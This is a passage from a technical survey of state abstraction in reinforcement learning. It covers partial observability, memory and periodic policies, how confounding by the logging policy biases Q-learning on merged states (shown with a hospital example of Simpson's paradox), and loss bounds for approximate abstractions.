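More recent work suggests that dependence on the start is accompanied by a second difficulty, multiple local optima. Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, studied policies that map the current observation to action probabilities. They generated random POMDPs and ran policy gradient from 50 random starting policies on each. The runs ended at noticeably different values, whereas the spread was negligible when policies could depend on the ground state. The POMDPs usually had several distinct local optima, and this became more common as the number of states grew.

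In a fully observed problem, switching to an action with a higher Q-value in one state cannot lower the value of any other state. When states are merged, the switch applies to all of them at once, so it may help in some and hurt in others. A search can therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would be better. Russo's guarantee for policy gradient does not rule this out, because the loss it allows grows with the largest gap in Q-value between merged states, and there is no reason to expect that gap to be small in random problems.

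### Markov and safe are different properties

A merged process can fail to be Markov and still lead a planner to an optimal policy. Hutter shows this with four ground states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, which φ merges by their second digit. State 00 leads to abstract state 0 or 1 with equal probability, while state 10 always leads to abstract state 1. The only way to see 0 twice in a row is to go from 00 to 10, so the next abstract state after two 0s is always 1. After a single 0 it may be 0, so the next abstract state depends on the history as well as the current abstract state.

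The rewards offset the difference. With γ = 0.9, the two members of abstract state 1 are each worth 5.26. State 10 earns nothing immediately but always leads to abstract state 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. State 00 earns 0.24 immediately and is equally likely to lead to a state worth 4.74 or one worth 5.26, so it is also worth 0.24 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.74. If the controller could also quit at any time for a single payment of 4, continuing would be better by 0.74 in both states, so knowing the history would not change the decision.

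The earlier proof that Q*-irrelevance is safe covers this case because it does not depend on the merged process being Markov. Hutter extended the result to abstractions that merge whole histories, in environments that need not be Markov.

An abstraction can also keep the merged process Markov and still lower the best achievable value. Suppose a fair coin sets a bit to 0 or 1 at every step, and the controller earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the bit and 0 otherwise. A controller that sees the bit can earn 1 per step. If φ drops the bit, a single abstract state remains, and each action earns 0.5 on average regardless of what happened before. The merged process is Markov, and the abstract model describes it exactly, but the best average reward per step has fallen from 1 to 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted total falls from 10 to 5.

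A test for Markov violations on the merged data would find no violation in the hidden-bit abstraction but would flag Hutter's harmless one. Such a test can detect useful information only if the history contains some trace of it, so it misses information that φ has removed completely.

### What memory can recover

The same distinction determines when memory helps. In the two-state example, a controller that remembers its last action knows which state it is in from the second step onwards, and loses at most 2 of the ground optimum's 10. In the hidden-bit example, remembering every past bit would not help, because the next coin toss is independent of them. The commuter's weather is also independent from day to day, so remembering the weather on past mornings cannot replace looking out of the window.

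Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out when a summary of the history is as good as the history itself. They consider a controller that keeps an internal state z and updates it from the old z, the latest action and the new observation. Two conditions together are sufficient, for every history h and action a:

E[reward | h, a] = r(z, a),

Pr(next z | h, a) = P(next z | z, a).

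z must predict the reward and its own next value as well as the whole history does. When it does, ordinary dynamic programming on z finds a policy as good as any that uses the history of observations, though it can still be worse than the ground optimum. In the hidden-bit problem, for example, a constant z meets both conditions, but the loss of 0.5 per step remains.

The belief always meets these conditions, but updating it requires the ground problem's transition probabilities, which a learning program usually doesn't have. Even when they are available, the update takes a lot of computation. Planning with the belief is also hard in the worst case. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* that finding even an approximately optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, which means researchers expect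 no algorithm to do it efficiently in every case.

A less demanding option is to keep a window of the last few observations and actions. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) points out that a policy with such a memory is the same as a memoryless policy on an enlarged state, so existing algorithms still apply. But the enlargement can undo the reduction in states that merging was meant to achieve. With 10 abstract states and 4 actions, a window of three abstract states and the two actions between them can take 10³ × 4² = 16,000 values. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) cites bounds in which the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the window length required to identify the ground state. The paper also proposes a way to measure how many steps back observations still affect a trained policy's output, which could show that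 a window is longer than necessary.

More data cannot make up for a window that is too short. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) separates estimation error from the error caused by dropping events older than the window. For a fixed window, the data needed to reach a given estimation error grows with the inverse square of that error, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Earlier results implied sixteen times as much. The error from dropping older events doesn't depend on the amount of data, but its bound falls by a constant factor with each step added to the window.

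Anderson and Montúfar tested whether memory also removes the multiple local optima. As they gave the policies more memory, the spread between runs narrowed, but it stayed well above the spread in the fully observed problem.

A controller can also use the history to estimate the current state and then act as if the estimate were certain. Bozkurt and colleagues bound the loss from this shortcut, including when the estimate is of an abstract state. When rewards and transitions vary smoothly between neighbouring states, the part of the loss due to estimation depends on the largest expected estimation error. They warn that such a controller never gives up reward to gain information. Suppose the commuter cannot see the weather but can pay 0.5 for a forecast that is always right. Buying it and then choosing the better option earns 9.2 − 0.5 = 8.7 per morning. A commuter who treats "dry" as certain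 doesn't buy the forecast and earns 8 by cycling every day.

### Policies that change with time

The controller in the two-state example succeeded by alternating between A and B, which required a clock but no memory of observations. Sinha and colleagues studied policies that follow a clock on a line of numbered cells, where the controller sees only whether its cell number is odd or even. The correct action is 0 in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and 1 in all other cells. A correct action earns a reward of 1 and moves the controller to the next cell, while a wrong action earns −1 and sends it back to cell 1.

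With γ = 0.9, a controller that knows its cell earns 10. The best stationary deterministic policy always chooses action 0, makes a mistake in cell 3 each time, and is worth 4.02. Randomising made almost no difference. The authors then searched all deterministic policies that repeat a schedule of L rules:

| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
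| Best value | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period is not always better, because a schedule that repeats every three steps cannot also repeat every four. It does repeat every six, so period 6 is at least as good as period 3.

A clock can sometimes replace a very long memory. In another example, an agent learns at the start whether its goal is up or down, walks along a corridor of 2n identical cells, and must turn the correct way at the end. A stationary policy with a window needs to remember more than 2n steps, but a policy with period 3 works for any corridor length because it stores the goal in the agent's timing. If the goal is down, the agent waits one step before setting off, so it reaches the end at a different point in the three-step cycle than if the goal were up, and the rule for that point is to turn down. This relies on every move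 taking exactly one step, since an unplanned delay could make the agent turn the wrong way.

Sinha and Mahajan proved that when a policy may change over time, some deterministic schedule is at least as good as any random one. They also describe an exact method for finding the best schedule. The designer tracks the joint probability of each ground state and internal state, and chooses a complete rule for every step in advance. But this requires the ground model, and *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) calls the method intractable for all but small toy problems.

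Learning a periodic policy from experience doesn't require a model, but each of the L rules has its own table of Q-values and receives only one update every L steps. The outcome also depends on how the program explores. On a problem with six ground states and two observations, Sinha and colleagues found that the best period-2 policy had a value of 6.79, compared with 2.63 for the best stationary deterministic policy. Their learning algorithm found the best period-2 policy under one of three exploration policies. Under the other two, it learned policies with values of 1.06 and 0.53, both worse than the best stationary deterministic policy.

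## How the training data decide which action looks best

A program that learns on merged states averages over the ground states in its data, which is why the choice of exploration policy mattered so much in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues. The effect is stronger when the person or program that chose the recorded actions could see details that φ drops. Each action's average then covers a different mix of ground states, so the worse action can have the higher average.

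### What Q-learning converges to

On merged states, Q-learning changes its estimate for action a in abstract state x only on occasions when the logging policy took a in x. The estimate can settle only where it equals the average of the update targets, r + γ max Q(φ(s′), a′), over those occasions. Singh and colleagues proved that it does settle, at the solution of

Q(x, a) = Σ Pr(s | x, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | s, a) max Q(x′, a′)].

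The outer sum runs over every s in x, the inner sum over every abstract state x′, and the maximum over the next action a′. P(x′ | s, a) is the probability that taking a in s leads to a state in x′. The key term, Pr(s | x, a), is the long-run share of the logging policy's uses of a in x that occurred in ground state s.

The proof groups the experience into long batches. In a long enough batch, each ground state's share of the experience is close to its long-run value, so the batch's combined update is close to an exact step towards the solution. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning, plus a fixed logging policy, long-run shares that don't depend on the starting state, and step sizes that never increase.

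Bayes' rule shows where the weights come from. Let d(s) be the share of time that the process spends in s, and μ(a | s) the probability that the logging policy takes a there. Then

Pr(s | x, a) = d(s) μ(a | s) / Σ d(s″) μ(a | s″), summing over every s″ in x.

Without merging, x has only one member, and its weight is 1 under any logging policy. Ordinary Q-learning therefore reaches the same answer however it explores, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. With merging, the answer can depend on exploration, because the weights depend on the logging policy through d(s). If the logging policy depends only on x, then μ(a | s) is the same for every member and cancels, so all actions share one set of weights, as in the averaging recipe of Abel and colleagues. If the logging policy depends on s, the weights can also differ between actions.

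Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan extended the result in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* to any stream of records in which the average rewards and the frequencies of next states approach fixed values, whether or not the merged process is Markov. Q-learning then converges to the solution of the decision process built from those averages and frequencies. An analyst who estimates an abstract model by counting transitions in the merged records, and then solves it, gets the same Q-values, so switching to a model-based method doesn't avoid the problem.

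Repeating the training doesn't reveal the logging policy's influence either, because runs can give similar estimates simply by sharing the same logging policy. Sinha and colleagues ran their algorithm with 25 random seeds for each exploration policy, and the estimates came close to the limit that their theorem predicts for that policy.

### Severe and mild patients

Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of severe and mild patients and one treatment decision to make for each. Severe patients survive 40 per cent of the time without treatment and 60 per cent with it. Mild patients survive 90 per cent of the time without treatment and 95 per cent with it. The clinicians can see how ill each patient is, and they treat 90 per cent of the severe patients and 10 per cent of the mild ones. With 2,000 patients, the expected survival figures are:

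| | Severe | Mild | Severity merged away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 540 of 900 (60%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |
| Untreated | 40 of 100 (40%) | 810 of 900 (90%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Let the reward be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Nothing follows the decision, so the discounted term in the equation is zero and each Q-value is a survival rate. Severe patients have a weight of 0.9 among the treated and 0.1 among the untreated:

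Q(treat) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635,

Q(do not treat) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.85.

A program that ignores severity learns not to treat, even though treating everyone would give a survival rate of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5 per cent and treating no one would give 65 per cent. The clinicians achieved 74.25 per cent, so replacing them with the learned policy would result in 185 more deaths in every 2,000 patients.

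The whole loss here comes from the weights, because the optimal policy is still available after the merge. Treatment is better for both groups, so the ground optimum is to treat everyone, which a policy that ignores severity can do. The abstraction satisfies π*-irrelevance but not a*-irrelevance, because the value of treatment differs between the groups.

If the hospital had assigned treatment by coin toss, severe patients would have a weight of 0.5 under both actions. The program would estimate 77.5 per cent for treatment and 65 per cent for no treatment, and learn to treat. The coin toss changes only the logging policy, not the patients or φ.

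The error can occur even when the clinicians' preference is weaker than 90 to 10. If they treat a share q of the severe patients and 1 − q of the mild ones, the program estimates 0.95 − 0.35q for treatment and 0.4 + 0.5q for no treatment. It makes the wrong choice once q exceeds about 0.65. If the clinicians favoured mild patients instead, with q = 0.1, the program would choose correctly but estimate the benefit at 46.5 percentage points instead of the true 12.5. Collecting more records under the same logging policy only makes these wrong estimates more precise, and an off-policy estimate that also ignores severity would have the same errors.

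### Why shared weights cannot reverse the choice

If both actions have the same weight w on severe patients, the estimated benefit of treatment is

w × (60 − 40) + (1 − w) × (95 − 90) = 5 + 15w percentage points.

This lies between 5 and 20 for every w from 0 to 1, so treatment would look better even with badly wrong weights. Shared weights could mislead the commuter because the best action depended on the weather, but here treatment is better in both ground states.

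Pearl (2016) shows in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that, in general, an action that raises the chance of success in every subgroup also raises it in the whole population, as long as the action doesn't change the sizes of the subgroups. As with the patients, this holds because each option's overall chance of success is an average of its chances in the subgroups, and the weights are the same for both options.

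The proviso matters because an action can affect which subgroup a case ends up in. Pearl cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a mayoral election. The property would be a good deal whoever wins, but buying early makes a disastrous candidate more likely to win. Buying can therefore be sensible after the election, whatever the result, but not before it.

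Using the same weights for every action protects only a single decision. In Jong and Stone's four-state example, the planner used one set of weights for both actions but still chose badly, because the first action determined which of the merged states came next.

In the hospital, treatment doesn't change how ill a patient was beforehand. Severity and treatment are correlated in the records only because clinicians chose whom to treat. The 85 per cent figure correctly describes how patients fared when clinicians left them untreated. But the policy depends on how all patients would fare if no one were treated, and that figure is 65 per cent.

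### Confounding and the choice of variables

Statisticians call severity a confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. The reversal between the subgroups and the total is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* traces it to earlier papers by Pearson (1899) and Yule (1903).

Adding the missing variable to the state is correct for severity, but adding variables doesn't always help. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a treatment that affects recovery partly through blood pressure. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment leaves out the benefit of lowering it, so the combined figures are correct in that case. A designer who builds states from time windows could make this mistake by including a measurement taken after the treatment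 began.

A single variable passes Pearl's test if the treatment does not affect it and it blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome. Severity passes because, in the example, it is the only reason treated and untreated patients differ. Blood pressure after treatment fails because the treatment affects it.

The data alone cannot show which variables pass. Pearl credits Lindley and Novick with showing in 1981 that opposite decisions can be correct for identical tables, depending on how the data arose. He also constructs a model with five extra variables. Each time the analyst adds one, the apparent effect can change sign, and the correct answer alternates between the finer and the coarser table. A more detailed representation is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth. Someone choosing φ needs to know what the people who generated the records could see and how they made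 their decisions.

If the records contain severity but the deployed policy cannot use it, the analyst can still correct the weights by estimating survival separately for severe and mild patients and averaging with the same population shares for both actions. For the hospital, those averages are 77.5 and 65 per cent. If the records omit severity, reweighting cannot recover it, and the hospital needs a randomised trial or further assumptions about what is missing. *BECAUSE* (2024) uses such assumptions. Its model separates hidden variables that link states to actions through the logging policy from those that affect the environment's transitions, and it assumes that their distribution stays the same over time.

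A designer with a simulator can also avoid this problem by drawing the ground state from fixed weights before choosing the action. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that Q-learning on merged states is then ordinary Q-learning on a smaller problem, so the standard convergence results apply. The paper still presents the method as mainly useful for initialising a better algorithm, because the resulting policy has to choose the same action for every state in a group.

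### Retraining after deployment

Once a hospital uses the learned policy, new records reflect that policy and the weights change. What happens next depends on which exceptions the hospital allows.

Suppose the hospital treats no one. The estimate for no treatment falls from 85 towards 65 per cent as new patients arrive. The estimate for treatment stays at 63.5 per cent because there are no new treated patients, so not treating still looks better. As with the commuter's bus forecast, the prediction now matches what the hospital observes.

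If the hospital instead treats a random 5 per cent of new patients and retrains only on the new records, the estimates become 77.5 and 65 per cent and the choice switches to treatment. Pooling the new records with the original 2,000 delays the switch until about 7,700 new patients have arrived, because most of the treated patients in the pool still come from the old, confounded data.

Retraining can then reverse the choice again. Suppose the system recommends treatment for everyone, but clinicians override it for half of the mild patients. All the untreated patients are now mild, and 90 per cent of them survive. The treated group includes all the severe patients, and 71.7 per cent of it survives. A system retrained on these records again recommends treating no one.

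In problems with several steps, such reversals can continue forever without anyone overriding the policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives a small example. From the start, an agent goes either left through states B and D, earning 0 in total, or right through states C and E, earning 2. The learner stores one shared value for B and E, and another for C and D.

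In the first version, the reward still to come is 0 from B, 1 from D, 2 from C and 3 from E. An agent that goes left visits only B and D, so it learns a value of 0 for B's pair and 1 for D's pair. Going right leads to C, which is paired with D and so appears to be worth 1, and the agent switches to going right. It then visits C and E, and learns a value of 2 for C's pair and 3 for E's pair. B is paired with E and so now appears to be worth 3, and the agent switches back to going left. At every stage, the learned values are exactly correct for the states that the current policy visits.

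Young and Sutton change only the order of the rewards along each path to produce two other outcomes:

| Reward still to come from B, D, C, E | Apparent value of left and right after going left | Apparent value of left and right after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | switches every time |
| 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | keeps whichever policy it has |
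| 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | always ends up going left |

In the last row, even an agent that starts with the better policy abandons it. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning 30 times on each version, with 5 per cent random exploration, and saw all three patterns. In the last version, the runs at first moved towards the better policy and then suddenly dropped to the worse one. They also found oscillation with a neural network that received a different input for each state but had too few hidden units to give each state its own value.

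Geoffrey Gordon described this kind of switching as "chattering" in a 1996 report on Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. He later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that Sarsa's estimates cannot grow without limit if the policy changes only between episodes. While the policy is fixed, the updates pull the estimates towards one point. Changing the policy moves that point, but there are finitely many policies, so all the points lie within a bounded region. Gordon warns that the bound is too loose to give much assurance that the estimates are useful.

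Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, attribute non-convergence to abrupt changes in the policy. When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a tiny change in the estimates can completely change the agent's behaviour, and therefore which states it visits. They proved that the process converges to a single policy from any starting point if the policy responds gradually enough to changes in the estimates and always gives every action some chance of being chosen.

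However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that this policy is good. In the first version of the left-right problem, the two apparent values are equal when the agent goes right half the time. That policy earns 1 on average, half as much as always going right. Young and Sutton's actor-critic programs, which adjust action probabilities gradually, settled on a mixed policy with roughly equal estimates. A gradual policy doesn't help in the last version, where left looks better by 1 whatever mixture the agent uses.

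Young and Sutton note that policy gradient avoids these cycles if it uses the complete rewards of each episode instead of learned values, because it then follows the slope of the true expected return. Russo's simulation showed the same advantage.

### When a policy makes a merge look harmless

An agent's own behaviour can also make a variable seem unnecessary. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

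An agent that moves at random has to remember the signal to predict the final reward. A trained agent moves up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, so its location then reveals the colour. Merging "upper path, green signal" with "upper path, purple signal" appears to lose nothing, because the second state never occurs under this policy and so has zero weight.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then tested them with a patch of ice that pushed them from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Average performance over ten trials dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer tell which goal was correct. The ice forced them onto routes that were also possible in the original maze but that the trained agents had stopped taking.

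The authors define a weaker form of model-irrelevance that applies only to the states a given policy visits and the actions it takes there. They prove that this condition never requires more variables than full model-irrelevance and sometimes requires fewer. At the extreme, predicting the rewards of a policy that never moves from the start requires no variables.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from the confounding studied in imitation learning, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlation. The hospital's original records resemble the imitation case, because the clinicians created the link between severity and treatment. In the maze, the agent creates the link between location and colour as it learns. Testing the merge on the trained agent's own data would reveal no problem, but data from an agent that moves at random would show that the signal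 still matters.

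## Merging states that are only roughly alike

Exact criteria are of little use when no two states match exactly. Abel and colleagues generated a random decision problem with 100 states in which no two had identical optimal Q-values, so merging under Q*-irrelevance removed none. Checking an exact criterion can also require solving the original problem first. Designers therefore merge states that agree to within a tolerance ε, and need to know how much value they can lose by doing so.

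### What a tolerance can cost

Abel and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Their approximate version of Q*-irrelevance allows φ to merge s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a,

|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε.

The approximate version of model-irrelevance requires, for every action a and abstract state x′,

|R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| ≤ ε,

|Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) − Σ P(s′ | s₂, a)| ≤ ε, summing over every s′ in x′.

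Let V_φ(s) be the true value, from ground state s, of the abstract-model optimum. If |S| is the number of ground states, the loss is bounded as follows:

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)² for similar Q-values,

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ [2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)] / (1 − γ)³ for similar models.

Both bounds hold for every starting state and any weights. For the first bound, averaging within a group shifts a Q-value by at most ε, and the shifts at later steps add up, with discounting, to at most ε/(1 − γ). The planner may overrate a poor action and underrate the best one by that much, so one bad choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Repeating such choices at every step adds the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). For similar models, the proof first bounds the gap in Q-values between merged states and then applies the first result.

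No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, so a bound above that figure says nothing. With 100 ground states, the bounds come to:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Loss bound for similar Q-values, ε = 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| Loss bound for similar models, ε = 0.01 | 1,802 | 1,980,200 |
| Similar Q-values: bound is informative below | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.005 |
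| Similar models: bound is informative below | ε ≈ 0.00006 | ε ≈ 0.0000005 |

The bound for similar Q-values is informative at γ = 0.9 but uninformative at γ = 0.99. Because Q-values can be ten times larger at γ = 0.99, the tolerance the bound needs is even stricter as a share of the largest possible value, falling from 0.5 per cent to 0.005 per cent. The bound for similar models is uninformative in both columns, although that criterion is easier to check from one-step data.

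In experiments, the losses were much smaller. Abel and colleagues solved five problems at γ = 0.95 and greedily merged states whose Q-values agreed to within ε. They weighted the states equally and used a random order in each trial. In a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns with the reward along the top, all cells in a row have the same Q-values, so even ε = 0 reduces 40 states to 10. In a ten-state chain, raising ε reduced the number of states without loss, and in a grid with mines the loss was very small.

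In a version of the Taxi problem, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 removed states without reducing performance, even though the bound at 0.02 allows a loss of 16 out of a possible 20. Above 0.025, performance fell abruptly. The paper's explanation is that a taxi earns its reward only by completing the trip, so losing one critical distinction between states can leave it with no reward. In the random problem, which has many near-optimal policies, the value declined smoothly as the tolerance grew. Merging required solving each problem first, so the results show how much merging is possible but don't provide a way to do it with little computation.

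### How the weights change the bound

Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* shows that, for one common method, the factors of 1/(1 − γ) are real rather than the result of a loose proof, and that they depend on the weights.

The method is value iteration with one stored value per group. Each round computes the best action's value in every ground state, using the stored group values for the next states, and then replaces each group's value with the weighted average of its members' values. As in the operations-research version of aggregation, the final policy picks an action in each ground state, so merging affects only the estimates of future value.

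Let Δ be half the largest difference in optimal value between two states in the same group. This is the smallest error that any single value per group could achieve. If the designer fixes the weights in advance, Van Roy's bound is

(1 − γ) × (largest loss from any state) ≤ 4γΔ / (1 − γ).

If the weights instead match how often the resulting policy visits each state, the bound becomes

(1 − γ) × (average loss over the states the policy visits) ≤ 2γΔ.

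Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a loss per step. At γ = 0.9 the two bounds are 36Δ and 1.8Δ, and at γ = 0.99 they are 396Δ and 1.98Δ. The bounds apply to slightly different measures of loss, a maximum and an average, which converge as γ approaches 1.

Van Roy proved that, for any γ, some problems come arbitrarily close to the first bound even with equal weights. This seemingly neutral choice of weights can turn a small difference within groups into a very large loss.

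The better weights are harder to obtain because the policy and the weights depend on each other. Van Roy warns that no consistent pair may exist, though no example with merged states was on record at the time. Young and Sutton's left-right problem, in which each policy makes the other look better, appears to be one. A small amount of random exploration guarantees that a consistent pair exists but adds a small term to the bound. TD(0), a learning rule that updates values along the path the current policy takes, reaches such a pair if it converges, but Van Roy left open whether it does.

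### When a finer abstraction does worse

Splitting the groups is an obvious response to a large loss, but it can make the abstract model's optimal policy worse. It cannot lower the value of the best expressible policy, because every policy available before the split is still available.

Suppose the commuter has three kinds of morning: warm and dry (70 per cent), warm and wet (10 per cent), and cold and dry (20 per cent). Cycling earns 10 when it is dry and 0 when it is wet, and the bus always earns 6. An app that merges all three with equal weights estimates 6.67 for cycling and recommends it every day, which earns an average of 9 per morning. The designer then adds a thermometer. On warm mornings, the app now averages 10 and 0, estimates 5 for cycling and recommends the bus. The commuter cycles only when it is cold and earns an average of 6.8. The extra information is correct, but it lowers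 earnings because errors that happened to cancel in the coarse model no longer do.

In *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues found similar reversals in problems with only one action, so their examples concern errors in the estimated value, not in the choice of policy. They had set out to prove that refinement always helps, as it does in classical planning, but proved that it does not always help.

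Their first result is about the average error of a model with equal weights. The following numbers fit their construction, with no discounting. State 1 ends the episode with a reward of 0. States 2 to 10 form a chain that leads, without reward, to state 11. States 11 to 100 each end the episode with a reward of 10, so every state except the first is worth 10. Merging all 100 states gives an estimate of 9.89 and an average error of 0.21. Splitting off states 11 to 100 makes their estimates exact but lowers the estimate for the other ten states to 5, although nine of them are worth 10. The average error over all 100 states rises to 0.5. The estimate for the smaller group is so low because state 1 is one of only two ways out of it, whereas state 1 barely affected the average when all the states were merged.

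The second result concerns interval models, whose most and least favourable cases give an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on the value. Three states each earn 1 per step, with a 0.7 chance of staying among the three and a 0.3 chance of ending. Each is worth 1/0.3 = 3.33. Merging all three gives that value exactly, and every way of splitting off one state makes the bounds wider:

| Grouping | Bounds for the pair | Bounds for the single state |
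|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 together | 3.33 exactly | 3.33 exactly |
| 1 and 2, with 3 separate | 2.89 to 3.89 | 3.02 to 3.72 |
| 1 and 3, with 2 separate | 2.50 to 4.78 | 2.75 to 4.34 |
| 2 and 3, with 1 separate | 2.25 to 5.29 | 2.90 to 4.11 |

After a split, the model stores separate ranges for the probabilities of moving to the pair and to the single state. The optimistic calculation can combine high values from both ranges, even though the two probabilities add up to 0.7 in every ground state. The bounds remain valid but become less informative. Tagorti and colleagues proved that a split cannot make interval bounds less informative when transitions are deterministic. Their first example, by contrast, is deterministic. They are unsure how much either result matters in practice.

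A third kind of model avoids the mixing by treating the merged states as a game, in which an opponent picks the ground state and the transition then follows that state's own probabilities. In the three-state example, every choice by the opponent keeps the 0.7, so the value stays at 3.33 after any split. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) compares averages, intervals and games. An averaged model's value can be too high or too low by any amount, with no indication of its precision, while the interval and game models give bounds guaranteed to contain the true value. The games also performed best in the paper's experiments. However, to choose which states to merge, the paper's method first analyses the whole ground problem, so it does not yet save that work.

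### How tight the newer bounds are

Kandemir and Çelikok give a bound for problems that last H steps. Let η_R be the largest difference in reward between merged states for the same action, and η_P the largest difference in their chances of reaching the abstract states, added up over all of them. They define

ε_rep = Hη_R + ½H²η_P.

The abstract model's optimal value is within ε_rep of the true optimum, and its value for any expressible policy is within ε_rep of that policy's true value. The policy that is optimal in the abstract model therefore loses at most 2ε_rep per episode. This bound grows with the square of the horizon, while Abel and colleagues' bound for similar models grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ) and with the number of states.

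Kandemir and Çelikok also proved that no bound of this form can be better by more than a constant factor. Their example merges two states that need opposite actions. The correct action has a small chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and the wrong action has none. After each failed attempt, the agent lands in either state with equal probability, so an agent that sees only the merged state is right half the time. With H = 10 and a chance of 2 per cent, ε_rep is 2. The return per episode is 0.69 for the ground optimum and 0.35 for the merged agent. The loss is 0.34, and the upper bound is 4. The bound is tight only as a description of how the loss grows, and in this example it is about twelve times the actual loss.

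The tolerable error also shrinks as data accumulate. In the worst case, learning through φ stays competitive with learning on the ground states only while ε_rep is below a threshold inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of experience. Four times as much experience therefore halves the tolerable error.

For the operations-research version, Li and Bertsekas proved that the error in the estimated value is at most d/(1 − γ), where d is the largest difference in optimal value within a group. Soft groups can make this bound very loose, because d does not depend on how strongly each state belongs to each group. One of their examples has two states that each lead only back to themselves and cost 0 and 1 per step, so at γ = 0.9 their total costs are 0 and 10. If each state belongs 99 per cent to its own group and 1 per cent to the other's, the estimates are off by only 0.85. But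 each group contains both states, so d is 10 and the bound is 100. Li and Bertsekas describe the bound as conservative.

Other recent work tightens the bounds. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights errors by how often the optimal and the abstract policy visit each state, so a bad merge adds little to the bound if both policies rarely reach the merged states. But a designer can't compute those frequencies without knowing the optimal policy. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a bound for groups in which one state represents the rest, and this bound is tighter than those from earlier bisimulation distances.

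*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives the controller more information instead. Its abstract model also conditions on the previous abstract state, because the chance of leaving a room by a particular door depends on where the agent entered. Local controllers that observe the ground state then carry out each abstract move. The paper's learning algorithm returns near-optimal policies and can correct overly optimistic abstract rewards, but it cannot change the state mapping φ.

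### Choosing the abstraction and the policy together

Guan and colleagues split the error in the abstract model's optimal value into two parts. It is at most

(2Δ + δ) / (1 − γ),

where Δ is again half the largest difference in optimal value within a group, and δ is the one-step loss from making all members of a group share an action. In the commuter's original problem, with accurate weights, dry and wet mornings are worth 92.8 and 88.8, so Δ is 2. Using one action for both loses 1.2 per morning, so δ is 1.2. The bound is 5.2/0.1 = 52, while the actual error is at most 12.8.

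Those terms require the optimal values, so Guan and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't need them. This bound is the largest change that one further step of planning makes to the abstract value in any ground state, divided by 1 − γ. For the commuter, the abstract value of 80 becomes 82 on a dry morning and 78 on a wet one, so the bound is 2/0.1 = 20. This is much closer to 12.8, but calculating it still requires the rewards and transitions of the ground problem.

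Their learning algorithm therefore uses an approximation. It seeks the policy and grouping that maximise the policy's value minus a penalty λ for each group. The groups are squares on a map, and the algorithm can split a square into quarters or merge the quarters again. It splits a square if the best estimated Q-value in any quarter exceeds the best in the whole square by at least 3(1 − γ)λ, since a split adds three groups. The algorithm updates the policy faster than the grouping, so the policy has time to adapt to each new grouping.

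The method reduced one maze from 64 cells to 28 groups. In a finer version of the same maze, with 256 cells and two added shortcuts, λ = 10 produced 34 groups and a policy that ignored the shortcuts. With λ = 5, the program kept 55 groups and returned a policy that used the shortcuts. The ground optimum was the same in both runs, but changing λ, the penalty on detail, changed which policy the program returned.

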